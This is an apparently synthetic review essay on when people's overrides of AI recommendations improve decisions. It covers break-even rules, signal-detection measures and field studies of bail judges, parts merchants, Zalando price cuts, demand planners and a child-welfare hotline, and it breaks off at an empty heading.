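# Helping people judge when overriding an AI system pays: elicitation, transparency and aggregation

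## What an override is worth and how to measure good judgement about it

Many workplace AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A model reads a loan application, a scan or a defendant's record and recommends an answer. A loan officer, doctor or judge then either follows the recommendation, which researchers call adherence, or decides differently, which is an override. Changing the number in a system's forecast is also an override. People keep the final decision partly for legal reasons. Software can't answer for a decision in the way a professional can, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight in high-stakes uses. The other reason is the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes.

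Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that people reject a good deal of accurate AI advice and accept a good deal of bad advice. The paper pools more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets. Researchers in operations research, economics, forecasting and human-computer interaction have therefore tried various aids. Some change the question people answer before deciding. Others show which inputs a system uses, why it made a recommendation or how sure it is. Researchers have also tried formulas that combine the person's judgement with the system's, and feedback on past overrides. Testing whether any of these aids works requires a value for a single override and a way to score someone's choice of which recommendations to override.

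### One override, three values

A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and has to decide whether to take a biopsy. An AI system recommends against it. She orders the biopsy anyway, and the laboratory later reports whether the lesion was malignant. (Twenty dermatologists judged 24 such images in one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.)

The value of an override is the loss that following the recommendation would have caused, minus the loss from the person's own decision. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy against an AI system's recommendation. A missed cancer is a loss of 100 units, a needless biopsy is a loss of 10, and a right decision is no loss. Her override is worth 100 if the lesion is malignant and −10 if it is benign. This is the override's realised value, and nobody can compute it until the laboratory reports the result.

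Its expected value depends on what she could know when she decided. Suppose 5% of lesions that look like this one, in patients with this history, are malignant. Then the override is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10, or −4.5 on average. She puts the chance of cancer at 20%, which makes the override worth +12 by her estimate, so she goes ahead. One time in twenty the lesion is malignant and she appears to have judged well, even though the override was a bad bet at these stakes.

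*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a version of this problem in research on human-AI teams. Studies often score these teams on accuracy after the fact, but it is fairer to compare them with the best performance possible given the information available at the time. The difference between the two standards shrinks over thousands of cases because luck averages out, but luck can account for the whole apparent effect of a single override, or of one described in an anecdote.

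The aids are meant to improve the person's own estimate, so they succeed if they bring the dermatologist's 20% closer to 5%. (An aid that gives her a new fact, such as the system's confidence, also changes the expected value, because she then knows more.) The estimate is a comparison between two decisions, which people do not always make. *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist, describes an experiment by the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst on what people would require before switching from their own judgement to an algorithm. They tended to compare the algorithm's accuracy with the score they needed for a bonus, not with their own weaker performance.

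The same essay contains a good argument against overriding at all. If an algorithm is right 75% of the time and a person 65%, how would the person know that a given case is one where the algorithm fails? If such cases followed a pattern, the algorithm's builders could use the pattern to improve it.

That works only for patterns in data the algorithm has. A physician may have noticed something that the structured health record leaves out. Private information is anything the person knows that helps predict the outcome and that the system does not use. It is the main reason to expect that someone who is worse than the system on average could still be right to override it in a particular case. The information doesn't have to be secret or subtle, but the person has to give it the right weight.

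### Four outcomes and the break-even rule

With two possible answers, a recommendation is right or wrong and the person follows it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the categories in this table, under slightly different names, to calculate the gain from having a person involved. The final decision is right after correct adherence and after a corrective override. The system alone would have been right in the cases of correct adherence and detrimental override. Correct adherence counts equally in both totals, so the gain is the number of corrective overrides minus the number of detrimental ones.

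The break-even rule follows from that subtraction. Let q be the probability, given what the person knows, that the system is wrong in this case. If each kind of mistake loses one unit, the override gains one unit with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is 2q − 1. This is positive only when q exceeds one half. Serious doubts about a recommendation are therefore not enough to justify an override. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the system is wrong should still follow it.

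The pooled data in *Beyond AI advice* show how hard it is to gain by overriding an AI. People's first answers differed from the AI's advice in about a third of cases. These disagreements were made up of 21% of all cases, where the AI was right, and 13%, where it was wrong, so the AI was right in about 62% of them. People kept their own answer in 66% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong. Per hundred cases, that is roughly 14 detrimental overrides and 10 corrective ones, or three or four fewer correct decisions than if people had always followed the AI. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.

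Unequal stakes move the break-even point for an override. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the example of an umbrella, where getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. Overriding a recommendation to leave the umbrella at home is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds one third, while overriding a recommendation to take it is worthwhile only if the chance of a dry day exceeds two thirds. The dermatologist's override, like taking the umbrella, was towards caution and so had the lower threshold, which at her stakes was about a 9% chance of cancer.

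With more than two options, the rule changes in another way, because a person who overrides a wrong recommendation can choose a different wrong answer. When the stakes are equal, an override is worthwhile only if the person's answer is more likely to be right than the system's. The system must still be wrong more than half the time, but that is no longer enough to make an override worthwhile.

### A hundred cases

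Take a system that is right in 80 of 100 two-option cases, with equal stakes, and vary what the person does.

| What the person does | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | Final decisions right | Share of errors overridden | Share of right recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74 | 10% | 10% |
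| Overrides five at random | 1 | 4 | 77 | 5% | 5% |
| Overrides ten, four of them errors | 4 | 6 | 78 | 20% | 7.5% |
| Overrides ten, six of them errors | 6 | 4 | 82 | 30% | 5% |

(The random rows give averages.) An aid that takes someone from 74 to 82 correct decisions has improved their judgement, because they override as often as before but pick better cases. An aid that takes them from 74 to 77 has not improved their judgement. They still pick cases at random but override half as often, which helps because each random override of this system reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average. A study that reported only final accuracy would make both aids look successful.

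Discrimination is the ability to override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and the last two columns measure it. The person who gets 78 has some discrimination, overriding 20% of the system's errors and only 7.5% of its correct recommendations, but would still do better to accept every recommendation. Because errors are scarce, discrimination has to be strong before overriding helps. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the share of errors overridden must be more than four times the share of right recommendations overridden. At 90% accuracy the factor is nine, and at 95% it is nineteen. A person whose overrides help can therefore start to do harm when the system improves, even if their skill stays the same.

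Someone who overrides 40 or more of these 100 recommendations also cannot be more accurate than the system, even if they override all 20 errors. Schoeffer and colleagues give a general threshold, which is twice the system's accuracy minus 100%. A person who follows a smaller percentage of the recommendations than this is always less accurate than the system. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%.

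They also construct two hypothetical aids that produce the same accuracy even though people follow the system very differently. The system is right 70% of the time, and without an aid people follow half its recommendations at random, for an accuracy of 50%. With the first aid, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and reach 60% accuracy. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct, so they also reach 60%.

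A person can also beat the system by luck. In the same paper's ten-case example, where the system is right seven times, a person who follows seven recommendations at random beats it 18% of the time. Adding cases does not always prevent this. Over 100 cases, with a system that is right 60% of the time, a person who follows a random 95% of its recommendations still has about a 31% chance of beating it. Luck helps more often when overrides are rare. In the table above, someone who overrides five recommendations at random will beat the system's score of 80 about one time in 20, compared with about one time in 250 for someone who overrides ten.

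### Discrimination, the rate of overriding, and trust

Accuracy mixes together how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they accept advice in general. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the AI disagree, counting it as a hit when the person follows correct advice and a false alarm when they follow wrong advice. The discrimination score, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted to positions on a normal curve. It is zero for someone who accepts advice at random, however often they accept. The bias score, c, is the negative of the average of the same two positions. It is positive for people who lean towards rejecting advice and negative for people who lean towards accepting it.

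In the pooled data, people accepted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. They could tell correct advice from wrong advice somewhat, but not well, and they had a marked tendency to stick with their own answer.

Whether bias or discrimination needs fixing depends on the task. In a dataset on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, barely better than chance. Accepting the AI's advice more often would have helped them a great deal, even with no improvement in discrimination. In a dataset on judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's bias was already close to neutral. Accepting more or less advice would not have helped them much, so a large gain would have required better discrimination. An aid that changes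 how often people override, without improving discrimination, can therefore still be useful, but telling people how accurate the system is or changing the default can often achieve the same effect.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related point with two imaginary forensic analysts who search thousands of digital files for suspects, each using a different AI system that they trust. The analysts can perform equally well but make different mistakes, because the two systems have different effects on how they weigh evidence. In a criminal investigation, it matters a lot whether those mistakes are missed suspects or false accusations.

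Trust is different from both discrimination and the rate of overriding. It is an attitude to a system as a whole, while overriding is something a person does in a particular case. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people short of time may follow a system they distrust, and confident people may override one they trust. Questionnaires about trust are also weak evidence of discrimination. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a nutrition experiment in which people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong predictions about the source of carbohydrate in a meal, but not significantly more likely to follow its correct ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used a scale of relatedness to the AI that included questions about trust. Scores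 on it correlated with accuracy (r = 0.26) and almost as strongly with over-reliance (r = 0.22), so they can't be used to judge whether people are choosing well.

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it demonstrably outperforms one's own judgement. Reducing it lowers the rate of overriding. In the hundred cases, that might take someone from 74 to 77, and eliminating the aversion would take them to 80. To get to 82, they would have to know which recommendations to reject.

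### What studies actually measure

Experiments have been slow to adopt these distinctions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) screened 729 search results and kept only the 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice appropriately. Even among these, the most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate takes into account whether the advice was right.

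Two better measures are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, relative AI reliance was 34% and relative self-reliance was 80%. Either is easy to raise alone. For example, someone who never changes their mind scores 100% on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance. An aid therefore shows better discrimination only if it raises one measure without an offsetting fall in the other.

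Both measures require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and both exclude cases where that first answer matched the advice. If a dermatologist and an AI both call a malignant lesion benign and she keeps her answer, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that nobody can infer whether she relied on the AI. Older studies, and the table of four outcomes above, count this case as following bad advice. The older method has one advantage: it works without a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces show the case and the recommendation together, and that making people commit to an answer first may anchor them to it. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure at least in part, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. These studies mostly don't measure how well experts tell good advice from bad when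 they work with a real system.

Measuring only whether people accept or reject advice can also miss good judgement that they show by adjusting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) placed treatments on a grid of fluid volume against vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Participants took up the plans that the AI mentioned about as readily when the advice was poor as when it was good. But their choice of adjusted plans, one step away on the grid, did depend on the quality of the advice, with an odds ratio of 6.64 (95% interval 2.90 to 15.2).

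### How much there is to recover

No aid can make people beat a system by more than their information allows. The limit is how well an imaginary decision-maker would do if they saw the case, the person's answer and the system's answer, knew how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picked the one more likely to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds its benchmark this way.

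Suppose the person in the hundred-case example writes down an answer before seeing the system's. The two answers differ in 30 cases, and the person is right in 12 of them. In ten of the 30, the person has a relevant fact that the system does not use, and is right eight times. In the other 20, the person is right four times.

Following the system throughout gives 80 correct decisions and following the person throughout gives 74, so the baseline is the better of the two, 80. The ideal decision-maker overrides only in the ten cases with the extra fact, for 80 + 8 − 2 = 86. Reaching 92 would take hindsight, which nobody had. The person's information is worth the gain from 80 to 86 here, so an aid that adds no new information can recover at most six correct decisions.

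Guo and colleagues then split a real person's shortfall into two parts by comparing them with a second ideal decision-maker, who must override exactly as often as they did. The person in the table who overrode ten recommendations, six of which were wrong, got 82 decisions right. An ideal decision-maker with ten overrides gets 86, so the four lost decisions all come from choosing the wrong cases to override, which is discrimination loss. Suppose another person overrides only five times, always where they have the extra fact, and is right in four of the five. They get 83. Nobody with this information could expect to do better with five overrides, so the three decisions by which they fall short of 86 are all reliance loss, from overriding too seldom. This second person needs encouragement to override more, but the same encouragement would probably make the first person's results worse, because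 they need help telling cases apart.

The benchmark changes how some published experiments should be interpreted. In the hotel-review task, even the ideal decision-maker does barely better than always following the AI, because people's own answers add so little. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to show people and AI together beating the AI alone, whatever aid it tested. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the US law-school admission test, people with AI advice did beat both the AI alone and people alone, but they captured only a small part of the available gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this explained little of the shortfall, nearly all of which came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases.

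The size of the gap has to be estimated, because no two hotel reviews are identical and nobody can observe how often the AI is right about a particular one. Treating each case in the data as fully known overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because it gives them the benefit of hindsight. Sorting cases into groups and finding the best choice for each group understates it. Guo and colleagues mainly report the first estimate, and say that the second led to the same conclusions. I would treat the size of any single gap as approximate and rely more on the split between the two kinds of loss.

 

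The same method measures the private information a person contributes, which is the difference between what the ideal decision-maker achieves with the system's predictions alone and what it achieves with the person's decisions added. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* argues that any information people use must show up as variation in their decisions. The comparison can also start from the person's decisions and add other information, which shows what people leave unused. In a task on spotting deepfake videos, a flickering face was the clue with the most unexploited value for unaided people and the least for the AI. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed that gap but did not close it.

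Decisions alone can hide private information, though. In the hundred cases, the person is right in only 12 of 30 disagreements. An analyst with just the two sets of answers would conclude that the system's answer should always be used and that the person adds nothing. The analyst can find the six recoverable decisions only if someone also records which ten disagreements rest on a fact that the system does not use.

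## What overrides achieve in practice

Outside the laboratory, overrides are hard to value because usually nobody learns what would have happened if the person had followed the system. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never finds out whether that defendant would have turned up for trial. Researchers have found ways around this problem in courts, companies and a child-welfare office, and the overrides they studied ranged from clearly harmful to clearly profitable.

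### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there gives bail judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) low. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends detention in the riskiest 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

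Comparing the judges with the algorithm requires knowing the misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released. But the judges jailed some of those people, and courts can record misconduct only for people who are released. Depending on whether we assume that none or all of the jailed people would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

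Angelova and colleagues used the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so every judge saw much the same mix of people. Yet some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers calculated each judge's release rate and the misconduct rate among those released. They fitted a straight line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how often the whole group would commit misconduct if released, which is also the misconduct rate of an algorithm that releases everyone below that score and nobody above it. Repeating this with other cutoffs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every level of leniency.

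The researchers could then compare each judge with a version of the algorithm exactly as lenient as that judge. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking of defendants but wants to release more of them will often override its recommendations, yet still match the misconduct rate of the equally lenient version. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently can have a lower or higher rate. The comparison therefore measures how well judges tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, and leaves out any general preference for release or detention.

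By this test 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (with a standard error of 6 points). About 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. The judges chose badly enough that 15.9% of the people they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. (Releasing everyone would still mean more misconduct in total, because more people would be free.)

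The most obvious objection to this result is that it relies on the extended line. When Angelova and colleagues stopped the line at the most lenient real judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges may also have cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

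To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest of the 62. The rest, the better group, are a looser category than the true top 10%, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the better ones lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts it used. Years of experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

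The difference between the better and weaker judges seems to come from private information, which the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from only the facts the algorithm had, which shows how the judges would have done if they had consistently applied their usual habits to those facts. The predicted decisions of the two groups had almost the same misconduct rate. The better judges' real decisions were better than the predicted ones and the weaker judges' were worse, so whatever else the weaker judges considered was harming their decisions.

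Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that included facts the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts did little to predict risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predicted risk better. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

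The better judges also ordered treatment and supervision more often, while the weaker ones preferred cash bail. Part of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from the treatment and supervision rather than from better choices about whom to release.

Public pressure changed how often judges overrode algorithmic recommendations, but not how well they did so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

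### Merchants and spare parts

A company can test overrides by following them in some places and ignoring them in others, which a court can't do. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, did this with a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool picked underperforming products to remove from its stores, but the merchants who chose the stock overrode it and kept more than half of them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer followed the merchants in some stores and the tool in a random selection of others, so the difference in profit directly measures what the overrides were worth.

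Stores that followed the merchants' overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the tool. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market (the growth stage). But most car parts are mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those, so the overall effect was negative.

The likely reason is that a new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, while merchants can ask suppliers about demand. During a car's warranty period, dealerships do the repairs and buy parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see early demand that an independent retailer doesn't. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers discuss this demand all the time.

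*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants' overrides raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. This time the merchants changed the demand forecast, and an inventory algorithm used the changed forecast to calculate stock levels.

The paper's web appendix, in which Kesavan and colleagues cover 17,476 products and 24 merchants, contains a useful piece of algebra about when a change to a forecast helps. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change. The new error is ε + η, and its variance is

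σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Merchants' changes add variance, σ²(η), to the forecast error, so the total variance falls only if cov(ε, η) is below −½σ²(η). Merchants have to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low, reliably enough to make up for the noise they add. If their changes are typically as large as the algorithm's errors, the correlation between the two has to be below −0.5. If the changes are half that size, it has to be below −0.25. A merchant with real private information can fail this test and make the forecast worse.

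These merchants passed that test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130. Their average change was only 0.32, so the gain came from telling products apart rather than from shifting all the forecasts up or down. Growth-stage products again stood out. Their average squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35, while the error for established products stayed at about 2.25. But accuracy and profit did not always move together. The merchants' changes raised profit more on products from large suppliers, even though the forecasts for those products hardly improved.

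Neither experiment compared changing an input with changing the final decision, and the two differed in other ways, so their results don't establish that only changing an input works. The earlier trial covered only products that the tool had already marked as underperforming, and every override in it was a decision to keep one.

### Blocked price cuts

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country every week. Managers can override it only to cut the price further, and they must apply the same discount everywhere. These cuts covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested them in two experiments that let managers propose cuts as usual and then blocked some at random.

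The first experiment ranked managers' proposed price cuts by the forecast difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. To limit the business risk, it blocked only cuts in the worse half of the ranking. The trial covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, without the managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by 30% and lowered sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is probably inflated, because profit without blocking was negative in part of the sample, which suggests a small base for the comparison. Blocking still clearly raised profit, though the benefit was 58% smaller for the better-ranked cuts within the worse half.

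The second experiment, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked every proposed cut in the treatment group for 13 days. Among the products concerned, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the cuts reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, though in this experiment the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. A company that looked only at the average might therefore wrongly conclude that its managers made no difference.

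The company's own forecasts could identify good overrides, including deeper discounts that the algorithm had not chosen. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm's safety limits, such as a cap on how far a price can move in one week, prevented it from choosing them. Managers can go past these limits, so some of the profitable overrides may have involved no private information. The harmful ones seem to come largely from applying a single discount to every country, which ignores differences in demand.

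Managers often discount to clear excess stock, and two weeks is a short time to judge those discounts. A longer trial might show better results for them.

### Demand planners

Companies have the most experience of overrides in demand planning, where staff adjust sales forecasts from statistical software. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a group of companies that changed 75% of their statistical forecasts on average. A food manufacturer changed 91%. A retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

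Forecast value added is the standard measure of whether adjusting forecasts is worth the effort. One common version is the value of an override with forecast error as the loss, which is the error in the software's forecast minus the error in the adjusted one. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 and a planner raises this to 120. If the company sells 130, the error falls from 30 to 10 and the planner has added 20. If it sells 105, the error rises from 5 to 15 and the planner has added −10.

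*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. That is better than chance, because random changes to an unbiased forecast would make it worse for nearly every product. But where the software's forecasts were biased, planners could have improved them by adjusting in the opposite direction, without knowing anything about the particular product.

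The direction of the change made a large difference. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, and upward adjustments were more likely to hurt. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, had already found that planners got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast, and attributed this to general optimism.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or told them little. One thing that can prompt an adjustment, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, is a large error in the previous forecast. Better information doesn't necessarily solve this. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which forecasters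 received the average sales increase from promotions, a baseline forecast and further details about the promotion. The details distracted them from the average, and they misread what the details meant. (Psychologists have several explanations for such mistakes.)

A company can also correct the planners' numbers afterwards. Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. If planners regularly raise forecasts too far, for example, a rule can scale back the increases while keeping some of the information in them. This improves the forecasts but doesn't help planners choose what to adjust.

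### A hotline with faulty scores

None of these studies involved a system that had broken down, but a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did malfunction. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs, often zeros for families that had a history. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

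De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. Staff overrode 34% of all displayed mandatory labels, and 43% of those that the fault had wrongly produced. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

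The investigations suggest that staff were right to worry. Among investigated calls scored 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. As with bail, though, these outcomes exist only for the calls that staff chose to investigate.

Staff may have done this without suspecting a fault. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. Someone who formed a reasonably accurate, independent view from these sources would override wrong scores more often than right ones. After the tool's launch, staff investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they had not simply ignored it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff might not be as good at reading the raw records.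 The study also doesn't show that staff made better decisions overall than they would have made by following the displayed scores.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws that require a human to check an algorithm assume that people can do the checking. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents. Some of the policies restrict decisions made by machine alone, others let officials override the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system. From a reading of the research, Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. They defer to bad advice, like the London police officers who believed facial-recognition matches to be right three times as often as they were. They also reject good advice, like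 judges who detain defendants whom the algorithm would release. Green adds that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and shift blame from the agency that bought the system to the official using it.

Most of the field evidence above appeared after Green's article, so it is a fair test of its argument. The bail study is closest to the government decisions Green has in mind, and it strongly supports the argument. If nine judges in ten do worse than the algorithm they oversee, a general right to override protects defendants poorly. The results for the demand planners and the first group of merchants also fit the argument, at least on average.

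Some people do have this ability, though. Some bail judges beat the algorithm, and the merchants who adjusted forecasts made money across the whole range of products. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as contrary evidence, but also cites another study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The cases contradict the strong claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but are consistent with the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can.

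Green advises improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or no longer using it. This is sensible when the agency knows what is wrong, but it helps less when nobody has found the fault, or when a merchant learns facts in conversation that never enter a database. Still, the Allegheny case gives some support to the worry about false security, because staff made up for many wrong scores one call at a time while the fault went unnoticed for a while.

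Green's main proposal is to require agencies, before they use a particular algorithm, to produce evidence that oversight of it works and to get public approval. The variety of these results is a good argument for that, because a universal rule requiring or banning overrides would be wrong in some cases.

### Where overrides have paid

Most of the gains came where people knew something the system did not use, such as what a supplier had said about early sales or what a family's file actually contained. But access to the information was not enough, since the weaker bail judges read the same kind of report as the better ones, and the forecasters in the promotion experiments had the right average in front of them. Zalando's profitable price cuts show that an override can also improve results by getting around a limit on the system.

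The profit gained from overrides also depended on a product's margin. In the later spare-parts experiment, Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the net profit gain from merchants' changes. In three of the four lowest tenths, the changes seem to have reduced profit. Merchants made somewhat larger changes to high-margin products, but among established products they changed high-margin forecasts only slightly more often than low-margin ones (82% versus 79%).

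The results of overriding also depend on who does it. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two, after allowing for statistical noise. A judge's record is therefore a fairly good guide to how that judge will do next. Even so, the weaker judges overrode as often as the better ones.

An organisation could therefore gain by accepting overrides only for certain products or from certain people, even if nobody's judgement improved. Some of the patterns it would rely on seem reliable. Overrides did better for growth-stage products in both spare-parts experiments, and Zalando ranked its managers' price cuts before it knew their results.

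## Why people misjudge their own overrides

As the weaker bail judges showed, private information only helps if people know how far to depart from a recommendation because of it. Many people seem to make the same compromise with the system every time, a habit that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They make an estimate, look at the system's forecast and settle somewhere between the two, giving the forecast the same weight whether or not they have important information that the system lacks.

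Averaging two forecasts can help because their errors usually differ and partly cancel out. The loss comes from using the same weighting across cases that need different ones.

### One weight for every case

The model has four quantities for each case. Call the outcome y (say, how many units of a product a shop will sell), the system's forecast a, the person's first estimate h and their final forecast f. A naive advice weighter's final forecast is

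f = w × a + (1 − w) × h,

where w is the weight on advice. At w = 0 the person ignores the system, and at w = 1 they adopt its forecast. The other quantities change from case to case, but w stays the same.

A constant weight can never beat weights fitted to each case. Suppose 0.5 is the best single weight for a set of cases. In each case, the best weight for that case gives an expected error no larger than the error from using 0.5, because 0.5 was one of the available choices. The total expected error across cases is therefore no larger either, and it is equal only if 0.5 is a best weight in every case. The argument works for squared error, absolute error or any other loss, but it assumes that the person can tell which weight suits which case. Someone who varies the weight for bad reasons can easily do worse than if they had kept it constant.

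How much the weight should vary depends on how much the system is missing. If neither forecast tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight on the system that minimises squared error is

σ²(h) / (σ²(h) + σ²(a)),

where σ(h) and σ(a) are the typical sizes of the person's and the system's errors. Take a person who is typically off by 20 units. The system is typically off by 10 on ordinary products and by 40 on products where it lacks an important fact. The best weights on the system are then 0.8 for the ordinary products and 0.2 for the others. A person who uses 0.5 throughout makes typical errors 25% larger than necessary on both kinds of product.

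### Two products

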